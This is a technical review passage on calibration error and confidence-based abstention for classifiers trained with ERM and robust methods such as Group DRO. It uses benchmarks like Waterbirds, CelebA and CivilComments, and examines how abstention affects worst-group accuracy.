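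| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.1 / 69.1 / 12.9 | 95.1 / 62.6 / 3.3 | 85.4 / 63.7 / 8.1 |
| Group reweighting | 91.8 / 86.9 / 7.0 | 91.9 / 89.7 / 7.9 | 82.5 / 72.5 / 12.0 |
| Group DRO | 88.8 / 78.6 / 9.1 | 91.4 / 89.0 / 8.0 | 81.8 / 70.6 / 12.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 89.8 / 75.5 / 8.2 | 95.2 / 64.1 / 2.6 | 83.5 / 68.7 / 32.9 |
| JTT | 88.8 / 72.0 / 9.0 | 90.4 / 70.0 / 4.1 | 83.3 / 64.3 / 10.2 |
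| DFR | 92.3 / 91.0 / 7.1 | 91.9 / 90.4 / 8.9 | 83.3 / 69.6 / 16.6 |

The ECE in each cell covers the whole test set, so it doesn't measure calibration on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy does limit the signed gap there, because confidence can't exceed 100%. On CelebA, the worst group's gap could be as high as 37.4 points with ERM. With Group DRO, the gap can't exceed 11.0 points on any of the four groups, even though the overall ECE more than doubled. On CivilComments, the limit falls only from 36.3 to 29.4 points.

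Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and calibration. The trade-off appears in the table for CelebA and CivilComments, where Group DRO raises ECE by 4 to 5 points, but not for Waterbirds, where every robust method lowers ECE. A likely reason is that the Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds, so better accuracy on the minority groups also raises average accuracy. CelebA's test set is not balanced in this way, so a classifier suited to balanced groups loses average accuracy on it. The Waterbirds result is therefore not evidence that robust training improves calibration on naturally collected data.

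In the CelebA test set, 13.3% of the people are blond, according to the group counts in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025). The published accuracies imply that ERM labels about 16% of the people in the test set blond and Group DRO about 21%. Precision, the share of "blond" answers that are right, falls from 76.4% with ERM to 61.5% with Group DRO. The log-odds calculation predicts this when training removes the terms that reflect how rare blond hair is.

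That shift towards "blond" could also account for most of the ECE of 8.0 points, if the ECE is computed from the probability of blond hair. If it is computed from confidence, the ECE may have risen because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same. If all the miscalibration were overconfidence, mean confidence would equal average accuracy plus ECE, which is 98.4% for ERM and 99.4% for Group DRO, a difference of only one point. DFR doesn't fit this second explanation, because its ECE of 8.9 points is higher than its error rate of 8.1%, and overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the error rate.

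CVaR DRO's ECE of 32.9 points on CivilComments is probably the easiest result in the table to repair, although it looks like the worst. The classifier's error rate is 16.5%, so at least half of its ECE must come from underconfidence. If all of it does, mean confidence is 50.6%, barely above the 50% minimum for two classes. The same pattern appears on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible answers. There, subtracting the ECE of 41.4 points from the accuracy of 75.1% gives a mean confidence of 33.7%, compared with a minimum of 33.3% for three classes.

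This makes sense for a method that trains on the highest losses. A probability near 50% keeps every loss near $\log 2$, or 0.69, while a confident error can produce a loss several times as large. The method ranked comments nearly as well as ERM did, so a temperature well below 1 should remove most of the calibration error without changing any prediction. Group DRO's 12.2 points may be harder to remove.

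Low overall ECE is a poor guide when choosing among trained models. Yang and colleagues tested 14 rules for choosing a model without group labels. Picking the model with the lowest validation ECE did worst. On average, the chosen model's worst-group accuracy was 17.9 points below the best available, and on CelebA the gap was 20.5 points. Picking the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class left an average gap of only 2.4 points.

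### Calibration on identity groups after robust training

Checking whether robust training makes calibration more equal requires results for separate groups, which *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* provides. Besides the ERM classifier described earlier, Surana trained the same network on CivilComments with group reweighting, capping the weights at 50, and with Group DRO. The table gives each group's ECE in percentage points, calculated from the published background value and each group's excess over it.

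| Comments that mention | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 1.0 | 2.5 | 11.8 |
| White people | 8.7 | 25.7 | 13.5 |
| Black people | 9.5 | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| Muslims | 7.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Christians | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Jewish people | 14.4 | 18.5 | 12.9 |
| Women | 3.9 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| Men | 4.3 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 9.6 | 17.8 | 11.4 |

Reweighting raised the ECE of every group. The excess over the background rose from 0.077 to 0.232 for comments that mention white people and from 0.085 to 0.230 for those that mention Black people. These increases are too large to be due to chance, even with only 276 and 146 comments in the two groups. The increases for the Jewish and Muslim groups are 0.04 to 0.05, and much of that could be noise.

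Changes in how the classifier ranks comments suggest a cause. Reweighting lowered the scores of both toxic and non-toxic comments that mention white people, relative to background comments. A random toxic background comment outscored a random non-toxic comment that mentions white people 78% of the time with ERM and 88% with reweighting. A random toxic comment that mentions white people outscored a random non-toxic background comment 95% of the time with ERM and 83% with reweighting.

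About a third of these comments are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. That higher rate justified higher scores under ERM, but balancing the groups removes this justification, just as it removes the attribute term for land backgrounds. The resulting probabilities are too low for the group as a whole. This explanation is incomplete because some scores rose substantially. The share of non-toxic comments mentioning white people that received a toxicity probability above 90% rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. These percentages are consistent with a rise from one comment to 19 out of about 183, so the increase is clear but its size is uncertain.

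With Group DRO, no group's ECE differed detectably from the background's, but the background's ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.118. The overall ECE is less certain because Surana gives 0.118 in the abstract, which is the background value, and 0.134 in the table of overall results. The 0.134 figure is inconsistent with the group results. With the same bins, overall ECE can't exceed the weighted average of the groups' ECEs, which would be only about 0.120 even if every identity comment were assigned the highest group value, 0.145.

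This run is also a weak test of Group DRO. Surana reports that the background still held 83% of the group weight, not far below its 91% share of the data. A run that gave identity groups more weight might have affected calibration differently.

### Whether equal but worse calibration is an improvement

Some would count the Group DRO result as an improvement. If the same score means different things for different groups, a moderator who removes every comment scored above some threshold treats those groups differently. When the error is the same everywhere, no group has more of it than another. It is also easier to fix, because a single correction fitted to all the comments can remove it without anyone having to know which identities a comment mentions.

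The objection to robust training is that it made calibration more equal by making it worse for almost every group. The ECE rose for the background and for seven of the eight identity groups. For comments about women, it rose from 3.9 to 12.5 points. It fell only for comments that mention Jewish people, from 14.4 to 12.9 points, and with 83 comments that change could easily be chance.

The apparent equality may also be partly an artifact of the measure. Noise inflates the ECE of small groups most when a classifier is nearly calibrated, so part of the excess under ERM would disappear under Group DRO even if the true differences between groups stayed the same. The intervals are wide too, and the excess under Group DRO could be as high as 12 points for comments that mention Jewish people. Two groups with the same ECE may err in opposite directions, and then no shared correction would help both.

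On these figures, Group DRO did not improve calibration. It would have if a single correction had lowered every group's calibration error, but the only shared correction Surana tried was temperature scaling, which left all three classifiers unchanged. For Group DRO, Surana attributes this to confidence that no longer tracks correctness. Alternatively, Group DRO may have raised toxicity scores across the board, which an intercept could correct but a temperature can't. Its average toxicity probability on non-toxic comments rose for all three identities for which Surana reports it, for example from 21.4% to 25.3% for comments that mention white people.

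### Recalibrating after robust training

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested recalibration more directly in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*. They took ERM and Group DRO classifiers that Jones and colleagues had trained and fitted a temperature to each on 500 validation examples. They then measured ECE on in-distribution test data and on data where the spurious correlation is reversed. In MultiNLI the spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never", which usually accompanies contradictions. In CivilComments it is a mention of Christianity. The table gives ECE in percentage points before and after temperature scaling.

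| Test data | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, in-distribution | 8.2 → 1.2 | 14.8 → 0.5 |
| Waterbirds, correlation reversed | 31.8 → 17.7 | 10.4 → 5.5 |
| MultiNLI, in-distribution | 9.0 → 2.2 | 8.2 → 2.5 |
| MultiNLI, correlation reversed | 22.7 → 13.2 | 10.3 → 4.2 |
| CivilComments, in-distribution | 3.7 → 1.2 | 10.2 → 8.1 |
| CivilComments, correlation reversed | 30.0 → 23.3 | 9.9 → 6.3 |

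Where the correlation is reversed, the Group DRO classifier has less than half the ECE of the ERM classifier on every dataset, both before and after temperature scaling. These test sets pool both labels, so the difference is harder to attribute to a calibrated classifier's low confidence in a rare label than it would be for waterbirds on land alone. The results are strong evidence that Group DRO made these classifiers less overconfident when the correlation reverses. Recalibrating an ERM classifier has limits. On CivilComments, temperature scaling reduced its in-distribution ECE to 1.2 points, but its ECE on the reversed data was still 23.3 points.

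After Group DRO, recalibration restored average calibration on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On CivilComments, temperature scaling removed only 2.1 of the 10.2 points, although the same step worked well for ERM.

The Waterbirds result may not apply to the natural mix. After scaling, the ERM classifier's mean confidence on the in-distribution test set was 87.9% and its ECE was 1.2 points, so its accuracy was at most 89.1%. On the training mix, predicting from the background alone would give 95% accuracy. The in-distribution test set therefore seems to contain many more misleading backgrounds than the training data, which would favor Group DRO.

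Balancing the groups shifts the log-odds by a constant, which a temperature can't undo because it only multiplies them. This may be why temperature scaling did so little on CivilComments. Platt scaling can undo the shift because it has an intercept. If a classifier relies only on the bird, adding back the class term of −1.20 makes it calibrated over the whole training mix. In the normal model, adding this term lowers accuracy on waterbirds on land from 95.0% to 90.0% and creates a gap of just 2.3 points.

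A separate intercept for each background would also add back the attribute term. The classifier would be calibrated within each background, but its gap on waterbirds on land would return to 20.6 points. So a practitioner can restore calibration on average and keep most of the benefit of robust training, but restoring it for every background brings back the original gap. This conclusion depends on the model, and testing it would require fitting Platt scaling after robust training and measuring the signed gap on each label-defined group.

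### Methods that work on confidence directly

Kumar and colleagues fitted those temperatures in order to combine the two classifiers. Their calibrated ensemble scales a standard and a robust classifier on in-distribution data, then adds their logits or averages their probabilities. The justification is Bayes' rule. If $s$ and $r$ are the outputs of the two classifiers, both are calibrated, and the outputs are independent given the label, then

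$$P(y \mid s, r) \propto \frac{P(y \mid s)\,P(y \mid r)}{P(y)}$$

When the classes are equally common, $P(y)$ is constant, so adding the logits gives the right answer. Without calibration, a classifier with inflated logits would have too much influence on the sum.

Independence is a strong assumption for two classifiers given the same picture. For the gull in the forest, the standard classifier's odds for waterbird are 0.16 to 1 and the robust classifier's are 10 to 1. Multiplying them counts the bird's features twice. The result is 1.6 to 1, or 62%, which correctly favors waterbird with modest confidence, but the right probability on the training mix is still 14%.

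On Waterbirds with the correlation reversed, scaling before combining raised the ensemble's accuracy from 66.9% to 81.1%, but on reversed CivilComments it lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 71.8%. Kumar and colleagues also prove, under the same independence assumption, that when a spurious correlation reverses, the ensemble's error lies between those of its two members. In that case the robust classifier alone is at least as accurate as the ensemble, so the ensemble is useful mainly for keeping accuracy on ordinary data. The results for each dataset include the ensemble's accuracy but give calibration errors only for the separate classifiers, so they don't show whether combining the classifiers narrows the gap.

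Evidential Alignment, the method of Ye and colleagues, gives the network a way to express how much evidence it has. For each of $K$ classes, the last layer outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$. The probability of class $k$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)$$

With two classes and no evidence, both probabilities are 50% and $u$ is 1. With 18 units of evidence for landbird and none for waterbird, the landbird probability is 95% and $u$ is 0.1. Training also penalises evidence in general, to discourage overconfidence.

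A second stage, which Ye and colleagues call evidential calibration, retrains the last layer on half of the validation set, drawing equally from each class. A correctly classified example has weight 1 and a misclassified one has weight $u$. Since $u$ is never above 1, the published formula gives errors less weight than correct answers and gives confident errors the least, although Ye and colleagues describe it as giving more weight to uncertain errors. In the example above, a gull classified as a landbird with 95% confidence would have a weight of 0.1.

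The method still raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA and from 57.4% to 80.2% on CivilComments. Much of the improvement on Waterbirds could come from the validation data, which has balanced backgrounds within each class. Drawing equally from each class therefore also balances all four groups, and retraining the last layer on this data removes the attribute term without group labels.

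Ye and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration error, despite the name of the second stage. If confidence is the highest class probability, their worst-group accuracies mean the signed gap can be at most 7.8 points on Waterbirds, 15.6 on CelebA and 19.8 on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell on all three datasets, by 2.2, 3.3 and 5.5 points. On CelebA and CivilComments, where the test data keep roughly the natural mix, the probabilities may therefore have the same problem as those from Group DRO.

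## What the gap does to abstention by confidence

Many systems use a classifier's answer only when its confidence is high and pass the other cases to a person. With ordinary classifiers, this raises accuracy on average. It often helps much less on a minority group, and it can lower accuracy on a group that the classifier mostly gets wrong.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

A selective classifier answers when its confidence $c(x)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of examples it answers. Its selective accuracy is its accuracy on those examples, and its selective risk is its error rate on them:

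$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(c(X) \ge \tau), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P(\hat y(X) \ne Y \mid c(X) \ge \tau)$$

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. Risk and coverage can also be computed for a single group, with the same threshold used for all groups because the classifier usually isn't given each example's group.

According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Chow established in 1970 that a confidence threshold is the best rule when abstaining has a known loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and $d$ for abstaining. An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected loss of $1-q$, so the classifier should answer when $q \ge 1-d$. If the loss from sending a picture to a person is a tenth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 90%.

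The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right. If a classifier reports 95% confidence on images of waterbirds on land but is right only 60% of the time, its answers pass the threshold with an average loss of 0.4, four times the loss from asking a person.

### Misstated probabilities and poor ranking

A large signed gap doesn't by itself determine how well abstention works. Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on 100 waterbirds on land.

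| Classifier | Right answers | Wrong answers | Signed gap (points) | Accuracy, threshold 90% | Accuracy, threshold 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 at 98% | 40 at 92% | +35.6 | 60% | 100% |
| B | 60 at 92% | 40 at 98% | +34.4 | 60% | 0% |

Classifier A's probabilities are inaccurate, but it gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one. A 90% threshold is too low for this group, and a higher one removes every error. Classifier B gives its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones, so raising the threshold removes the right answers first.

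A temperature of 1.5 lowers a confidence of 98% to 93% and one of 92% to 84%. With the threshold still at 90%, classifier A now answers only the 60 pictures it gets right, and classifier B answers only the 40 it gets wrong. With two classes, a larger logit margin means higher confidence at any temperature, so temperature scaling keeps the order of the predictions. The risk–coverage curve therefore stays the same, and only the threshold for each point on it changes.

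Adding an intercept to the logits, as in Platt scaling, can change how answers rank by confidence. If the logit for waterbird is −3 on one picture and +2.5 on another, the "landbird" answer on the first is more confident than the "waterbird" answer on the second. Adding 1 to both logits gives −2 and +3.5, which makes the "waterbird" answer the more confident one.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how predictions rank by confidence, because confidence depends on all the logits. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how much this helps by comparing each classifier with an ideal one of the same accuracy that ranks all its correct predictions above its incorrect ones. For three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly narrowed the distance to the ideal. Averaging five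 separately trained networks narrowed it most, because averaging changes the ranking.

### Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls

Jones and colleagues conducted the founding study of abstention and spurious correlations. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with ERM on five datasets and plotted each group's accuracy as coverage fell. Average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy on the worst group (the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention) changed differently.

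| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest tube | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Mixed, with little improvement |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation word | Rises slowly |

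Even on MultiNLI, the most favourable dataset, abstention widened the differences between groups. When average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second worst. The error rate fell by less than a third on the worst group and by more than three quarters on the second worst.

The X-ray result has the clearest practical importance. The worst group is patients with fluid around the lung but no support device, who may not yet have been diagnosed or treated. A hospital that relied on the classifier's most confident answers could miss these patients.

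The results don't depend on using the softmax probability as confidence. Jones and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats stable probabilities as a sign of confidence. The curves were similar or slightly worse.

### Why a mostly wrong group gets worse

The explanation of Jones and colleagues uses their signed margin, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. A threshold $\tau$ on their confidence scale removes all examples with margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the margin in a group, with density $f$, the selective accuracy is

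$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Raising the threshold a little increases accuracy only if it removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones:

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} > \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

In an invented example, a classifier labels 40 of 100 blond men correctly. At 60% confidence it gets 20 right and 25 wrong, at 80% it gets 14 right and 21 wrong, and at 95% it gets 6 right and 14 wrong. The test set also contains 1,900 other people, on whom the classifier does much better.

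| Threshold | Coverage, everyone | Accuracy, everyone | Blond men answered | Of whom right | Accuracy, blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.8% | 100 | 40 | 40.0% |
| 80% | 87.8% | 95.5% | 55 | 20 | 36.4% |
| 95% | 71.0% | 98.0% | 20 | 6 | 30.0% |

Abstaining below 80% confidence removes half of the right answers on blond men but only 42% of the wrong ones. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that abstention worked very well.

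Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, accuracy rises steadily with the confidence threshold if accuracy without abstention is above 50%, and falls steadily if it is below 50%. The family includes the normal distribution and symmetric mixtures of two normals with equal variance. The result fits CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. It doesn't explain Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the worst groups started above 50% but had margin distributions with a long tail of confident errors, and accuracy eventually fell.

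The theorem also applies to the earlier normal model of waterbirds on land, in which the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the training mix. Suppose a classifier using only the bird could reach 90% accuracy on equally common classes. The calibrated classifier then gets 37.0% of waterbirds on land right. If it abstains below 90% confidence, it answers 42% of them and gets 28% of those right. If the bird alone were enough for 95% accuracy, the same threshold would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land from 65% to 73%. So abstention can lower accuracy on a label-defined group even when the classifier has no miscalibration on the training mix.

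### Comparison with abstention that ignores groups

Abstention can raise a group's accuracy and still help that group less than it should. To test for this, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, it keeps the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers as the real classifier, but picks them at random from all those the classifier would give without abstaining.

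In the invented example, a threshold of 95% keeps 76.7% of all right answers and 15.2% of all wrong ones. Keeping the same shares among blond men would leave about 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones, an accuracy of 77%, but their actual accuracy at this threshold is 30%. On all five datasets, the ERM classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than they would have if the threshold had kept the same shares of right and wrong answers in every group.

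A necessary condition shows how hard the reference is to beat. If the worst group's accuracy is above 50%, a classifier can match the reference at every threshold only if

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{\text{error rate on the others}}{\text{error rate on the worst group}}$$

$f(0)$ is the density of predictions at 50% confidence. With error rates of 40% in the worst group and 5% in the others, the worst group's density must be at least eight times that of the others. A classifier that is confidently wrong on the worst group makes few predictions near 50% confidence for it, so the first abstentions remove too few of the group's errors.

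### Abstention after Group DRO

Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Group DRO. These classifiers had similar accuracy across groups before abstention, and their worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell. It improved almost as much as the group-agnostic reference, falling slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The margin distributions of the worst group and the whole dataset had also become much more alike, which equal accuracy alone would not guarantee.

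There were a few exceptions. Accuracy on two MultiNLI groups dropped once the classifier answered less than 1% of their examples, but 17 of the 20 most confident examples that Jones and colleagues inspected from these groups were mislabeled. Accuracy on two CivilComments groups improved only slowly, and removing comments on which annotators disagreed brought these groups closer to the general pattern.

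The Group DRO and ERM classifiers differed in more than their loss. On Waterbirds, Group DRO training used a penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as ERM's and a learning rate 100 times lower. Some of the improvement could therefore come from regularisation, which also limits confident errors. The experiment shows that abstention can work well on a robustly trained classifier, but not how much of the improvement comes from Group DRO.

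### Newer models without training on Waterbirds

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested image–text models on the Waterbirds test set without training them on it. These models compare a picture with written descriptions and choose the closest one. The researchers used two sets of descriptions. One named only the two classes, as in "a photo of a waterbird", and the other named 200 species, whose scores they pooled into the two classes. They ranked predictions by the difference between the two class logits, which gives the same order as ranking by two-class confidence.

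The table gives the highest error rate in any of the four groups, in percentages, at two target coverages.

| Model | Class names, 90% | Class names, 70% | Species names, 90% | Species names, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 57.2 | 60.8 | 30.6 | 24.0 |
| LAION CLIP | 73.0 | 78.6 | 30.0 | 21.4 |
| SigLIP | 51.2 | 52.7 | 6.7 | 3.5 |

Further abstention raised the worst group's error rate where that rate was above 50% and lowered it where it was below 50%. The theorem about symmetric margins predicts this pattern, although SigLIP's rise of 1.5 points is small enough to be chance. The average error rate fell in all six cases.

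The share of pictures answered also differed between groups. With species names and a target of 80%, LAION CLIP answered 81.9% of all pictures but only 59.9% of those in its least-answered group. Selective error rates can't show this difference. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can also amplify disparities in decisions about people when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

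A different score can improve the ranking. Using only the larger logit instead of the difference lowered OpenAI CLIP's worst-group error with class names from 60.8% to 50.4% at the 70% target and raised average error from 24.6% to 25.9%. But on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, the same change raised worst-context error by 5 to 7 points at the 80% target. Sahoo and colleagues therefore don't recommend one score for every dataset.

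### Toxic comments that survive the filter

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* reports newer results for CivilComments. With the ERM classifier, overall risk fell from 5.35% to 0.75% as coverage fell from 100% to 70%. Surana writes that risk on comments mentioning white people stayed at 14% or more at every coverage level. The published abstention table, which lists each identity's excess risk over the background, doesn't quite support this. The last column below adds an estimate of the background risk, which should be close to the overall risk.

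| Coverage | Overall risk | Excess risk, comments mentioning white people (points) | Implied risk on these comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | About 24% |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | About 15% |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | About 15% |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | About 12% |

The discrepancy may arise because the curves behind the 14% keep the most confident 70% of each group, while the table applies one threshold to all comments. The figures for comments that mention Muslims suggest that the table does use a common threshold. Their implied risk roughly doubles between 80% and 70% coverage, from about 2% to 4.4%. A higher threshold can't add errors, so the classifier must answer at most about half as many of these comments at 70% coverage as at 80%.

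Whichever figure is right, abstention cut the risk on comments that mention white people by up to half. It cut the risk on other comments by far more, proportionally. The difference in risk from the background shrank from 20 points to 11, but the ratio grew from about 5 to about 16. The group-agnostic reference gives a clearer standard. Applied to these figures at 70% coverage, it would leave comments that mention white people with a risk of about 4%, a third of the implied 12%.

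Surana attributes the remaining risk to confident false alarms, and lists five non-toxic comments that received toxicity probabilities between 65% and 91%. These probably don't explain the risk at 70% coverage. The comments that the classifier stops answering between 80% and 70% coverage have an error rate of

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1.26\% - 0.7 \times 0.75\%}{0.1} \approx 4.8\%$$

Since the classifier is nearly calibrated overall, the threshold at 70% coverage must be around 95% or higher, which would exclude all five. Only 0.5% of the non-toxic comments that mention white people scored above 90%. Most of the remaining errors are therefore likely to be toxic comments that the classifier confidently called non-toxic. Treating identity words as a sign of toxicity would not explain those errors.

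### Why the two Group DRO results conflict

With Group DRO, Surana found that overall risk rose as coverage fell and that abstention had little benefit for any identity group, the opposite of what Jones and colleagues had found.

Differences between the classifiers explain part of the conflict. Jones and colleagues showed that abstention works when Group DRO has made accuracy similar across groups. Group DRO had not done so in Surana's experiment, where the excess error rate on comments that mention white people was 20.5 points with Group DRO and 19.9 with ERM, and the background still had 83% of the group weight. The studies also used different groups, and Surana's learning rate was five times as high. Jones and colleagues kept the version of their classifier with the best worst-group accuracy, after one pass through the data.

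Unequal accuracy explains why abstention failed to help every group, but not why overall risk rose. ERM classifiers also have unequal accuracy, yet abstention lowers their overall risk. Surana again attributes the failure to confidence that no longer tracks correctness, but the high ECE cited as evidence doesn't establish this, because a classifier with a high ECE can still rank its predictions perfectly, as classifier A illustrates. Abstention also worked on the CivilComments classifier that Jones and colleagues trained with Group DRO, even though Kumar and colleagues measured its ECE at 10.2 points.

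The general upward shift in toxicity scores suggested earlier is a more plausible cause. Suppose a classifier calls 850 of 1,000 comments non-toxic with 85% confidence and is right on 98% of them. It calls the other 150 toxic with 95% confidence and is right on 42%. Its overall risk is 10.4%, but a confidence threshold of 90% leaves only the "toxic" answers, with a risk of 58%. Subtracting 3 from each comment's log-odds of being toxic would raise confidence in the 850 to 99% and turn the other 150 into "non-toxic" answers at 51%. Abstention would then remove the doubtful cases first.

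Surana's results are consistent with such a shift but don't establish it. Group DRO raised scores on non-toxic comments and ranked comments by toxicity almost as well as ERM. A toxic comment outscored a non-toxic one 93% of the time under Group DRO and 94% under ERM. An evaluation error is also possible, given the conflicting values for overall ECE. Counting errors separately for "toxic" and "non-toxic" answers at each coverage level would help settle the question. If a shift is responsible, the errors left at low coverage should be mostly "toxic" answers, and adding an intercept fitted on validation data should make risk fall again as coverage falls.
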